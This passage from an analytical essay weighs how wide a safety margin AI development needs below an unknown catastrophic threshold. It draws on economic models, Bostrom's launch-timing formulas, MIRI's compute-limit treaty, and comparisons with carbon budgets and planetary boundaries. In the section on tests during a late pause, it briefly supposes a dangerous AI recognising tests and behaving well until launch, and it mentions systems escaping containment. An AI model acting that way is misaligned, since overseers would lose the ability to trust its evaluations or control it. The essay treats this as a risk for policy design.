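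If pulling back reduces the damage, a larger legacy calls for more caution. Suppose that survivors would keep something, and would keep more if society depended less on advanced AI when the catastrophe struck. A developer who took one year to reach level 4 has a legacy of 34%, and so about a 14% chance that the catastrophe strikes in the coming year. Retreating by one unit for that year gives up 20, so it is worthwhile if it would save at least about 150 in a catastrophe. After two quiet years at level 4, the chance for the following year is only about 6%, and the same retreat would have to save more than 300 to be worthwhile.

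The retreat should therefore be temporary. Liski and Salanié simulate a pandemic in which too many infections could make the health system collapse after a delay. A government that mainly wants to prevent deaths starts with 230 infections and imposes a complete lockdown. As time passes without a collapse, it relaxes the lockdown and lets infections return to 230. A larger legacy lengthens the lockdown but doesn't change the final level. A government that puts more weight on the economy never locks down. It lets infections rise from 32 and finally holds them at a level that is higher when the legacy is larger.

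Beliefs about legacy may explain why Sweden had looser Covid-19 rules than Finland and Norway, although the countries had similar values and hospitals. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that nobody could contain the virus and that strict lockdowns would only delay its spread. The explanation fits, but it was proposed after the event and was not tested against others.

Human extinction would destroy everything, so the legacy argument gives little support for retreating to guard against it. The case for retreat would be stronger if pulling back could prevent a catastrophe that has already been triggered, for instance because operators shut down a dangerous system before it acted. Liski and Salanié exclude this possibility. In their model, a triggered catastrophe always arrives and the decision-maker can't alter the delay. Anyone who proposes a retreat from today's AI on these grounds therefore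 has to explain what it would prevent or save. Diekert, by contrast, finds that delay does not alter the rule of one step or none, but the users in that model can't reduce the damage by pulling back.

### Why survival can call for more caution

Guillouet and Martimort study a decision-maker who can slow an activity but never reverse it. The activity brings benefits and adds to a total, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Once the total passes a hidden tipping point, a catastrophe can strike at any time and end all further benefits. Three effects determine how much activity is best.

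The *irreversibility effect* is the ordinary reason for restraint, because each action permanently uses up some of the room before the tipping point. It applies even when people know exactly where that point is. The *pseudo-learning effect* also favors restraint. As years pass without disaster, it becomes more likely that the tipping point is still ahead, so there is more to gain from not crossing it, and activity should fall. The *end-of-support effect* weakens the case for restraint. Near the far end of the range of possible tipping points, the decision-maker is almost sure that the tipping point has already been crossed, so restraint has little benefit.

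In the paper's numerical example, unrestrained activity is 2 units a year, and the catastrophe strikes an average of one year after total activity passes the tipping point. A planner who knows that the tipping point is at a total of 10 units starts at 0.59 units a year. A second planner thinks there is a 90% chance that the tipping point had already been passed at the start and a 10% chance that it is at 10. This planner starts at 1.85 units a year, close to the unrestrained rate. After five years without a catastrophe, the second planner sees only about a 6% chance that the tipping point had been passed at the start, and has become the more cautious of the two. The end-of-support effect raises the last activity before the total reaches 10 by only about a millionth of a unit.

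Someone who thinks it is too late for caution should therefore become more careful with each year that passes without disaster. But the model is a poor guide to how far AI development should go, for the same reason as the cake analogy. It assumes that a planner who stops gets no further benefit, so the planner never stops for good.

### Limits below a level already reached

If a catastrophe happens as soon as its threshold is crossed, retreating from a level that has proved safe gains nothing. Tsur and Zemel showed this, and Liski and Salanié prove it under weaker assumptions. MIRI's proposal to limit training to well below the frontier therefore needs some other justification. Delayed effects, better algorithms and wider use could each provide one, though not equally well.

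Delayed effects justify a retreat only when past steps are likely enough to have already set off a catastrophe and pulling back would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié show this for a carbon budget, where the threshold is a total amount of emissions. If the risk from past emissions is small, the planner should hold the total where it is. Above a certain level of risk, the planner should first bring the total down, then return to the old level and stay there. This argument for retreat does not fit MIRI's treaty well, since people could go on using existing models, including those above its limit. If one of these models had already set a catastrophe in motion, a ban on training new ones would do little to reduce the damage.

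Better algorithms are a stronger reason, because they make any fixed limit on compute less effective over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI uses, a fixed limit meant to prevent anything stronger than today's models for five years has to start at 1/243 (1/3^5) of frontier compute. A limit that cuts compute may therefore only hold capability at today's level. This supports a limit that falls as methods improve, or one that starts low enough to allow for several years of improvement, but it does not support reducing capability.

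Survival also shows only that a model was safe in the ways people have used it. A system that is harmless when it answers questions for a few thousand people may be dangerous when millions of copies run companies, laboratories and power grids. Society can therefore move closer to the threshold without anyone training a new model. The natural response is to limit how much control people hand to AI systems, or how many copies they run. A lower limit on training would help only indirectly, by making it harder to build models that people want to trust with more control.

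### Learning by doing and by waiting

Developers can learn from tests, accidents and research, as well as from whether a catastrophe happened. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) divides this learning into two kinds. *Learning by doing* comes from scaling the technology up, which risks irreversible harm. *Learning by waiting* comes from time spent at a given level, which delays the benefits.

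Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next level of AI is dangerous. Moving to it gains 20 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not, so the expected loss is 4. Suppose also that a year of research on existing systems would reveal the danger, if it is real, 60% of the time. The developer can wait for the result and go ahead only if the research finds nothing. In that case, the chance of danger falls to about 9%. Before counting the loss from delay, this plan has an expected gain of 8, so waiting is worthwhile if a year's delay loses less than 8. If the research could never reveal the danger, the year would be wasted unless people used it to make the next level safer.

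A regulator usually can't see what a company is learning. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) identifies the rule that gives the regulator the best guaranteed result whatever the company learns. The company is keener on development than the regulator because it captures more of the benefits or bears less of the harm. Under the best rule, the company pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing extra as it develops the technology further, and must stop at a *hard quota*, a level of development it may not exceed.

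Below the quota, the company remains free to stop if it receives bad news. If even the company wants to stop, the regulator would too, so the regulator has no reason to interfere. The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the company is confident enough to continue but the regulator would stop if it held the same belief.

Weak optimism is likely when disasters are extreme and rare, because confidence grows as long as none occurs. Suppose a company is 40% confident that its technology is safe and, if the technology is harmful, each unit of development has a 20% chance of revealing it. After two units that reveal no harm, the company is 51% confident. If it gains 1 per unit when the technology is safe and loses 1 when it is harmful, it now wants to continue without limit. Suppose society has the same gains and losses but also loses the square of the level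 reached if the technology is harmful. At level 10, the company expects to gain 0.2 and society expects to lose about 49. An ordinary tax on each unit raises the confidence the company needs to continue, but the company can still reach it after a longer period without revealed harm.

If the regulator also learns, the quota should change with the regulator's beliefs. A company's growing confidence is not in itself a reason to raise the quota, because the regulator can't tell whether that confidence comes from strong evidence or only from a lack of disasters. This favours giving AI regulators their own testers and access to models.

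The 2026 paper extends the analysis to development over time. The best rule is now an *adaptive speed limit*, a ceiling on how far the technology may have advanced by each date, which the regulator sets according to what it has learned by then. The regulator should choose the ceilings it would follow if it controlled development itself. If the company chooses to go more slowly than the limit allows, that also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the rules that give the best guarantee whatever the company learns and however keen it is to advance, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later with a clearly better one. The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels. This result is useful for a safety margin because a regulator under pressure from a profitable industry will often have an excuse to change the rules.

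The guarantee covers what the company might learn but doesn't extend to where the threshold might be. The regulator still needs a prior to set the ceilings, so a careless prior will lead to poor limits. The model also has only one company, which cannot break the rules. It treats a technology as either beneficial or harmful, with the harm growing as the technology advances, and includes no hidden catastrophic threshold. Because progress in the model is irreversible, the ceiling can never fall, so the results can't justify a limit below the frontier.

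The results also do not show that anyone would learn from scaling up AI whether it is dangerous, because they hold regardless of what the company learns, even if it learns nothing. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, the company can learn about the danger in time only by waiting, and only if research on weaker systems reveals something about stronger ones.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits for AI should be, but they judge one past proposal, a 2023 open letter in which many public figures called for a pause in giant AI experiments. They write that, with hindsight, the call seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. The second reason is fair, since a pause would have delayed that knowledge. The first is weaker, because someone who in 2023 put the risk of a catastrophe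 in the next few years at 10% would still have expected a 90% chance of seeing none.

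## Counting the cost of stopping early

A pause in 2023 would have delayed both the benefits of stronger models and the lessons people have learned from them. Every wide margin causes losses of this kind, but they are easy to overstate. Some of the benefits don't require further progress, and others lie beyond the catastrophic threshold, so people could never have them.

In the ten-unit example, a developer who stays at level 0 gives up 12.5 in expected value. Level 0 is worth 100, and the best option for a developer who doesn't know where the threshold is would be level 2.5, with an expected value of 112.5. Level 10 is worth 300, but the 200 gap between it and level 0 overstates the loss, because the threshold lies somewhere in those ten units and nobody could collect the full amount. A developer who knew the threshold's location could stop just short of it, which under the even prior would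 be worth 200 on average. That is 87.5 more than the expected value at level 2.5, and this difference is the value of finding out where the threshold is.

### What people would go without

The largest benefit at stake is probably medical. About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Superintelligence might also help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Jones's growth model suggests how large the economic gains could be.

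A halt would prolong people's exposure to dangers that stronger AI might reduce. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that humanity can already build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise.

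Some of these benefits don't require superintelligence. MIRI's treaty would leave existing models in use and allow exemptions for medical technology. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that less autonomous AI could also bring ambitious benefits, so people don't have to choose between building superintelligence and giving up hope of becoming wiser or more capable.

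Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a fifty-year delay would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years today. But he doubts that AI just short of human level would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world.

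### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a daily risk of death that looks small but accumulates. Surgery concentrates the danger in a few hours and, if it succeeds, brings many healthy years. Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette instead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else.

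People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everybody. The launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. That limit depends on a near-complete cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

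Few people would accept a 97% chance of dying soon, and Bostrom told readers of the forum version that the figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. Many people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, which suggests that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. Bostrom models this with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26 from health economics. Applying it to the two life expectancies lowers the limit only to about 93%. However, as with incomes in Jones's model, choices about ordinary lifespans are weak evidence about a life of 1,400 years.

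### When to launch

If safety research is making AI less dangerous, developers can also wait. Suppose a launch today has a probability p of catastrophe, and research reduces p at a rate g per year. Waiting carries a yearly hazard m of losing the benefits of a successful launch, for instance because people die before it happens.

Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of a successful launch by g × p per year and loses m × (1 − p). The right time to launch is when the two are equal:

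p = m / (m + g)

The table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year.

| What waiting puts at risk | Yearly hazard | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 7% | 20 years |
| Civilisation (an illustrative figure) | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

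Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which is one divided by 40. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Using the higher rate for everyone assumes that a child is as likely to die next year as a pensioner, so it overstates deaths during a short wait. The lower rate understates deaths during a long wait, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. On these assumptions, the best wait for people now alive is therefore somewhere between 9 and 20 years.

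The cost of waiting also differs from person to person. Somebody with a 5% chance of dying each year should want a launch after four years, when launching carries a 33% risk, while a healthy 20-year-old loses very little by waiting longer. Bostrom adds that poor people and people in misery have less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would generally launch earlier.

This simple model counts only value after the launch. If research made no progress at all, g would be zero and the formula would recommend launching immediately even at a risk of 99%, because it gives no weight to the lives people could lead without superintelligence. To include them, let V₀ be the value of continuing without it and V₁ the value of a successful launch. The rule becomes

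p = m / (m + g) × (1 − V₀ / V₁)

With 40 and 1,400 years, this correction lowers the launch risk only from 20% to 19.4%. If life without superintelligence is half as valuable as life with it, the launch risk falls to 10% and the wait grows from 9 years to 16. If it is nine tenths as valuable, the launch risk is 2% and the wait is 32 years. A wide margin therefore sacrifices less when weaker AI and ordinary medicine can achieve more.

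Bostrom's formulas include life before the launch and also allow for discounting. With the same starting risk of 50%, the same rate of progress and a yearly hazard of 2.5%, they give these waits:

| Quality of life after a successful launch | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.5 years | 11.6 years |
| Twice as good | 9.3 years | 6.7 years |

Discounting reduces the present value of living for 1,400 years to that of about 33 years, compared with about 18 for an ordinary remaining life. This makes the gain from a launch smaller, which favours waiting for lower risk. But if a launch would also make life much better, people miss years of that improvement while they wait. Discounting gives those early years the most weight, so in that case it favours launching sooner.

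### People now alive and people not yet born

Bostrom's calculations cover only people who already exist, and he leaves future generations to later work. This restriction matters a great deal because, by Bostrom's own account, his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made humanity more likely to survive. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which defends giving great weight to the distant future, cites that earlier work as a precedent. If humanity could last another million years, a delay of 10,000 years would use up only 1% of that time. It would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, provided the wait itself were safe.

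Even modest concern for future people changes the best time to launch. A reader of the forum version recalculated Bostrom's model for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The best launch date for people now alive is eight months away, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

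In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom also ignores what living people want. He thinks that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question rather than answer 20% or even 1%. Häggström argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The surgery analogy is weak on this point because a patient can refuse an operation, but a launch would endanger even those who had refused it.

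Bostrom defended the paper on the forum as an analysis of one moral view among several, and said he would not argue that this view is correct. He also replied that analysing a choice is different from deciding who should make it, and that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked about extinction in the simplest way did not consider it uniquely bad. This is some evidence that ordinary people give the distant future limited weight, but not that they would risk extinction for a longer life.

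Several readers also questioned whether everyone would receive the 1,400 years. Rich people or powerful governments might keep life-extending treatments for themselves, or use AI to permanently dominate everyone else. Either possibility lowers the average value of a launch that avoids extinction, and the second could make launching worse than not launching. The case for accepting a high risk therefore requires confidence about both what superintelligence can do and who will control it.

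### What a pause must achieve

A pause makes development safer only if something improves while it lasts. The table shows the simple model's results for different rates of improvement, again with a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly rate at which the risk falls | Wait if the yearly hazard is 2.5% | Wait if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 39 years |
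| 50% | 5 years | 11 years |

If safety doesn't improve during a temporary pause, the pause is pointless, because the danger will be the same when it ends. The only sensible options are then to launch superintelligence immediately or never, depending on how much people value life without it. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. The longest waits make sense when safety improves slowly but the gains still clearly outpace the losses from waiting.

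Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom tries values from no progress to a 99% fall in risk each year, and acknowledges that the extremes may be unrealistic. Growiec and Prettner give reasons to doubt that research on today's models will quickly solve the problem. They report a consensus that the current method of training models on human feedback will not work for AI that outperforms people at everything, and they argue that developers must get such a system right on the first critical attempt. They also find that current spending on safety is far too low. More money might therefore speed up safety research even without a pause.

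A pause could also help by locating the threshold rather than moving it. Suppose the values in the ten-unit example are annual benefits to the world. A ten-year pause at level 0 gives up 12.5 a year compared with advancing to 2.5, or 125 in total. If research during the pause found the threshold, developers could then gain an average of 87.5 a year more than without that knowledge, and would make up the loss in less than two years. Even with only a 10% chance of finding it, the average gain would cover the loss in about 14 years. This calculation leaves out discounting, but it shows that a pause can be worthwhile even if its research will probably fail.

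Bostrom thinks a pause would achieve most if it came late. Until developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once an AGI is ready to launch, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom imagines very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some scenarios developers should even hurry towards AGI to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

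This advice assumes that developers can recognise the last safe place to stop. In the model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so an unlaunched system is safe to study. If, as MIRI fears, nobody could contain such a system once it existed, the late pause would begin after the threshold had been crossed. Companies also use their most advanced models for their own research before releasing them, so there may be no clear moment of launch. Bostrom grants that deployment may be gradual but expects the reasoning to carry over. That holds only if the early stages are much safer than the later ones, and developers who don't know where the threshold is don't know whether they are.

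Tests during a late pause might help, and Bostrom also models them. The system starts with one of seven equally likely risk levels, from 1% to 99%, and fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, research has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass then lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Shifts this large depend on dangerous systems failing more often than safe ones. If a dangerous system could recognise the test and behave well until launch, a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety.

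An earlier pause avoids the danger of keeping such a system but gives researchers less to work with. They could still develop theory and study existing models, while governments prepared inspections and emergency powers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that improvements in human intelligence could also lower the risk from AI, which would favour a longer delay, but warns that war or a *hardware overhang* could raise the risk. An overhang builds up when chips and algorithms keep improving while developers are barred from training stronger models. When the pause ends, developers can suddenly train much stronger models, and society has had no experience with the levels in between. A pause is less likely to create an overhang if it also restricts research on chips and algorithms, as MIRI's treaty would.

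Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. An exemption for national security could move AI work into secret military projects, and rivals might continue elsewhere. Enforcing a strict worldwide ban could require an oppressive system of control. These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, and several depend on how governments design the pause. Even a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

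A pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom describes officials who postpone a launch each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A fixed end date would prevent this, but it could force a launch before the research had succeeded. Governments would do better to state at the start what the pause is meant to find out or improve, which results would justify going further, and when they will reconsider the pause if those results don't appear.

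## Comparing AI limits with carbon budgets and planetary boundaries

Environmental scientists have spent decades setting limits short of dangers they can't locate exactly. A *carbon budget* is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a given chance of limiting warming to a chosen level. *Planetary boundaries* are proposed safe limits for nine natural processes that human societies depend on, including the climate and the flow of fresh water. Anyone setting a limit on AI can borrow methods from both, but the right width for the safety margin is harder to transfer.

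### How to derive a carbon budget

Carbon dioxide warms the planet almost in proportion to the total amount that people have ever emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, puts the effect at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. To turn this ratio into a budget, somebody has to choose a temperature limit and an acceptable chance of exceeding it.

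Suppose the limit is 1.5°C above the average temperature of 1850–1900. Human activity had already caused 1.24°C of warming on average over 2016–2025, and Forster and colleagues expect changes in other emissions to add 0.10°C. This leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide:

0.16 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes

The count starts in the middle of that decade. People emitted about 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and Forster and colleagues subtract another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost. Apart from rounding, this leaves their published budget of 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last about three years.

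That budget gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and a better chance requires a smaller budget, because 0.45°C is a middle estimate and each tonne may cause more warming than estimated.

| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C (billion tonnes) | Years at 2025 emissions | Budget for 2°C (billion tonnes) | Years at 2025 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 | 1,050 | 25 |
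| 67% | 80 | 1.9 | 860 | 20 |
| 83% | 30 | 0.7 | 690 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 | 600 | 14 |

Raising the chance of staying within the 1.5°C limit from 50% to 90% reduces the carbon budget by 120 billion tonnes, or 92%. That is about 3 billion tonnes per percentage point, slightly less than four weeks of emissions. For the 2°C limit, the same improvement reduces the budget by 450 billion tonnes, but only 43%.

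The allowance for error is about the same in both cases. Using a 90% budget means assuming that each tonne causes roughly one and a half times as much warming as the middle estimate. Near the limit, people have already used most of the available room, so an allowance of that size takes nearly everything that remains. An AI regulator who waited until development was close to a limit before adding a margin would face the same problem.

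The budgets also act as a prior over how much carbon dioxide would take warming past the limit. Forster and colleagues' estimates for 1.5°C run from a 90% chance of staying below it with 10 billion tonnes to a 10% chance with 480 billion. Within that range, each further 10 billion tonnes has a 4% to 6% chance of taking the world past the limit if the earlier ones did not. Before choosing a budget, a government can therefore see how much it would have to cut emissions for a better chance of staying below the limit. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP comes with no such probabilities.

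These probabilities cover only uncertainty about the immediate effect of each tonne. Depending on how far people cut methane and other emissions, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the entire amount left for 1.5°C. If Forster and colleagues also allow for delayed warming and other poorly understood effects, some of the safest budgets become negative, meaning people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to get back below the limit.

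Scientists also revise the budgets as they learn more. The 1.5°C budget is about 370 billion tonnes smaller than the one the IPCC calculated for 2020 onward. Emissions since then account for about 250 billion tonnes of the difference. Revised estimates account for the other 120 billion, which is almost as much as remains in the budget. Most of that revision comes from a new estimate of how much warming will follow as air pollution, which reflects sunlight, declines. AI researchers understand their scale much less well, so they should expect larger corrections, in either direction.

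### A chosen limit is different from a threshold

The 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement is a target that governments chose, not a physical threshold that scientists discovered. Forster and colleagues publish carbon budgets for every tenth of a degree up to 2°C. For a 50% chance of staying within each limit, every additional tenth adds between 180 and 190 billion tonnes of CO2 to the budget. Thompson (2026) reports in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that the UN acknowledged in September 2026 that the world would exceed 1.5°C. Exceeding the limit makes severe damage more likely, but governments can still choose how far they exceed it and for how long.

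The 50% and 67% figures in climate policy are odds of staying under 1.5°C, a target that people can miss and survive. An AI regulator who borrowed them would be accepting the same odds for a limit where a miss means ruin. The figures also leave out dangerous changes in the climate that may begin below 1.5°C, so even a 90% chance of staying under that limit does not mean a 90% chance of avoiding dangerous change.

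Climate policy has two margins, one between planned emissions and the temperature limit and another between that limit and the dangerous thresholds. AI policy also needs both. A treaty could keep nearly every training run below its legal limit and still fail if the limit was too high.

### Boundaries at the cautious end

Earth scientists introduced the planetary boundaries framework in 2009 and revised it in 2015 and 2023. For most of its nine processes, they define a zone of increasing risk and place the boundary at the cautious end. The other end is the high-risk line, beyond which severe and lasting damage becomes likely.

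The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million (ppm) and the high-risk line is 450 ppm, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025*. Before the industrial revolution, the air contained about 280 ppm. If 350 ppm corresponds to level 0 in the ten-unit example and 450 ppm to level 10, staying within the boundary leaves the whole uncertain range unused.

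Thompson reports that the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in 1987 and had reached 426 ppm by 2026, so people have used about three quarters of the range between 350 ppm and the high-risk line. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers on the study by Forster and colleagues, reports that the concentration has recently risen by about 2.6 ppm a year. At that rate, it would pass the high-risk line in about nine years.

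| Measure | Boundary | High-risk line | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm | 450 ppm | 423 ppm |
| Extra heating from human activity | 1.0 watt per square metre | 1.5 | 2.97 |
| Original forest still standing | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Seawater's suitability for building shells (aragonite saturation) | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety tests | 0% | Not set | Exceeded |
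| Ozone in the upper atmosphere | 277 Dobson units | 263 | 285.7 |

The first two rows measure the same process. Carbon dioxide is still below its high-risk line, but total heating, which also includes the effects of other gases and pollution, is at about twice its high-risk line. People who want to show that there is room left can choose carbon dioxide as their measure. AI companies can similarly choose between training compute and various capability tests, so a regulator should name the deciding measure before anyone knows the readings.

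PIK's 2025 assessment found that people had exceeded seven of the nine planetary boundaries: climate, living nature, land use, fresh water, nutrients from fertiliser, ocean acidity, and synthetic chemicals and other new substances. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles were still within safe levels. Ocean acidity joined the list that year, partly because scientists had revised their estimate of pre-industrial conditions and tightened the boundary to match. Thompson reports that all seven were at their worst recorded values by the 2026 assessment.

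The boundary for synthetic chemicals works like the strong form of the precautionary principle, since it allows no releases without adequate testing. The other boundaries are closer to limits on risk, though they don't specify a probability. A boundary can indicate where danger may begin, but it doesn't account for what people gain by crossing it, so a government still has to decide whether the benefits of going further justify the risk.

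### Do the boundaries mark real thresholds?

Critics of the planetary boundaries framework object that many of its nine processes have no known global threshold, so a single global boundary suggests a sudden change that nobody has shown to exist. Overusing a river or polluting a lake can ruin it, but the damage is local, and a global total may not show where it happens.

Recent research partly supports the critics. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) rates the evidence for tipping points, beyond which a change sustains itself. For the Amazon rainforest, it reports high confidence in local tipping points, medium confidence in regional ones and low confidence in one for the whole forest. For permafrost, it reports medium confidence that regions can tip and medium confidence that there is no global tipping point. Lakes can certainly tip, but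 they do so individually.

Defenders reply that boundaries were meant to mark rising risk, not the point at which catastrophe begins. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 revision, compares crossing one to having high blood pressure, which is "not a guarantee that you're going to have a heart attack" but makes one more likely. In their full assessment, Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025) also describe a risk that grows beyond each boundary, but concede that they can't yet say precisely how it grows.

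This defends the framework well but weakens the case for stopping exactly at the boundary. Doctors decide when to treat high blood pressure by comparing its danger with the side effects of the drugs. If environmental damage also rises gradually, governments can compare the harm and benefit of each further step, and sometimes a step beyond the boundary will be worthwhile. Some harms from AI, such as fraud and job losses, can grow gradually too, and ordinary cost-benefit reasoning suits them. The arguments for a wide margin against ruin apply only if some level of AI development brings a sudden, permanent loss.

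### Where climate thresholds may lie

Some parts of the climate probably do have thresholds, and scientists can estimate them within a range. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025.

| System | Estimated tipping range | Part of the range below 1.37°C | Time for the change to unfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1–1.5°C | 74% | Fast |
| First threshold in West Antarctica | Possibly as low as 1–2°C | 37% | Centuries to millennia |
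| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.4°C | 22% | 1,000 to 10,000 years |

The coral range comes from Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, which gives 1.2°C as the central estimate, so the reefs have probably passed their threshold already. The Antarctic range comes from *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming* (2026). It finds that the ice sheet has several thresholds, since some basins lose ice gradually while others collapse beyond a critical temperature. Crossing the first threshold would eventually destroy about 40% of West Antarctica's marine ice, which rests on ground below sea level.

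Armstrong McKay and colleagues recently raised the top of the Greenland range from 3°C to 3.4°C. With a uniform prior over the range, this lowers the chance that warming has already passed the threshold from 26% to 22%, although the new research gave no reason to think a low threshold was less likely. A uniform prior is also a poor summary of what scientists believe. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* puts the likely threshold for Greenland at around 1.5°C, near the low end of the range. According to 张 (2026), in *报告：极地部分冰盖或已越过气候临界点*, a report by the University of Exeter and the British Antarctic Survey warns that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets may already have crossed their thresholds.

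Thresholds can also move. Deforestation makes the Amazon more vulnerable to heat, so protecting the forest lets it survive more warming. The speed of warming may matter more than its level for an important system of Atlantic currents, according to a study covered in Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*. Fast progress in AI could likewise bring the catastrophic threshold closer by leaving less time to build defences.

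### How much a hidden threshold changes the climate target

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, calculate how the possibility of crossing a tipping threshold should affect climate policy. The policymaker in their model doesn't know where the threshold is and learns about it by watching how the climate responds in each period. Crossing the threshold changes how the climate behaves permanently, and the policymaker then has to adapt.

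The possibility of climate tipping points lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C and raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time. A margin of 0.5°C is large. The carbon budgets that give a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C and 2°C differ by 920 billion tonnes of CO2, or almost 22 years of emissions at the present rate.

This is a substantial margin, but the policymaker still lets the planet warm. The threshold has a much larger effect in the ten-unit example, where a developer who was sure there was no threshold would go to level 10 and one who expects a threshold stops at 2.5. Much of the difference comes from what each model assumes about the loss. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, people go on living in a damaged climate after the threshold is crossed, while in the ten-unit example crossing it leaves nothing.

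This assumption strongly affects the best stopping level. If crossing the threshold destroys a share d of the value at the stopping level and the survivors keep the rest, the best stopping level under the even prior is 5/d − 2.5, up to a maximum of ten. That gives 2.5 for a total loss and 7.5 for a loss of half, and if the loss is 40% or less, the developer should never stop. The climate results are therefore a reasonable guide if AI can do only recoverable damage, but if crossing the threshold would cause extinction, the margin should be much wider than any of these climate models implies.

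### The differences point by point

| | Climate | AI | Effect on the AI margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and past cases | Well-tested physics and earlier warm periods | No theory of where control fails and no past case | Wider under cautious rules, sometimes narrower under expected value |
| Scale | Each tonne has nearly the same effect | Each operation buys more ability every year | Wider |
| Damage before the threshold | Already visible and growing | May reveal little about the catastrophe | Wider because there is less warning, narrower because stopping prevents less ordinary harm |
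| Delay | Often decades to millennia | Unknown, possibly very short | Wider ahead of the frontier, with less reason to retreat behind it |
| Reversibility | People can sometimes return in time | Loss of control may be permanent | Wider |
| Gains from going further | Mostly energy that has other sources | Possibly rapid growth and new cures | Narrower |
| Known substitutes | Available for many uses | Partial at best | Narrower |

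### Evidence and measurement

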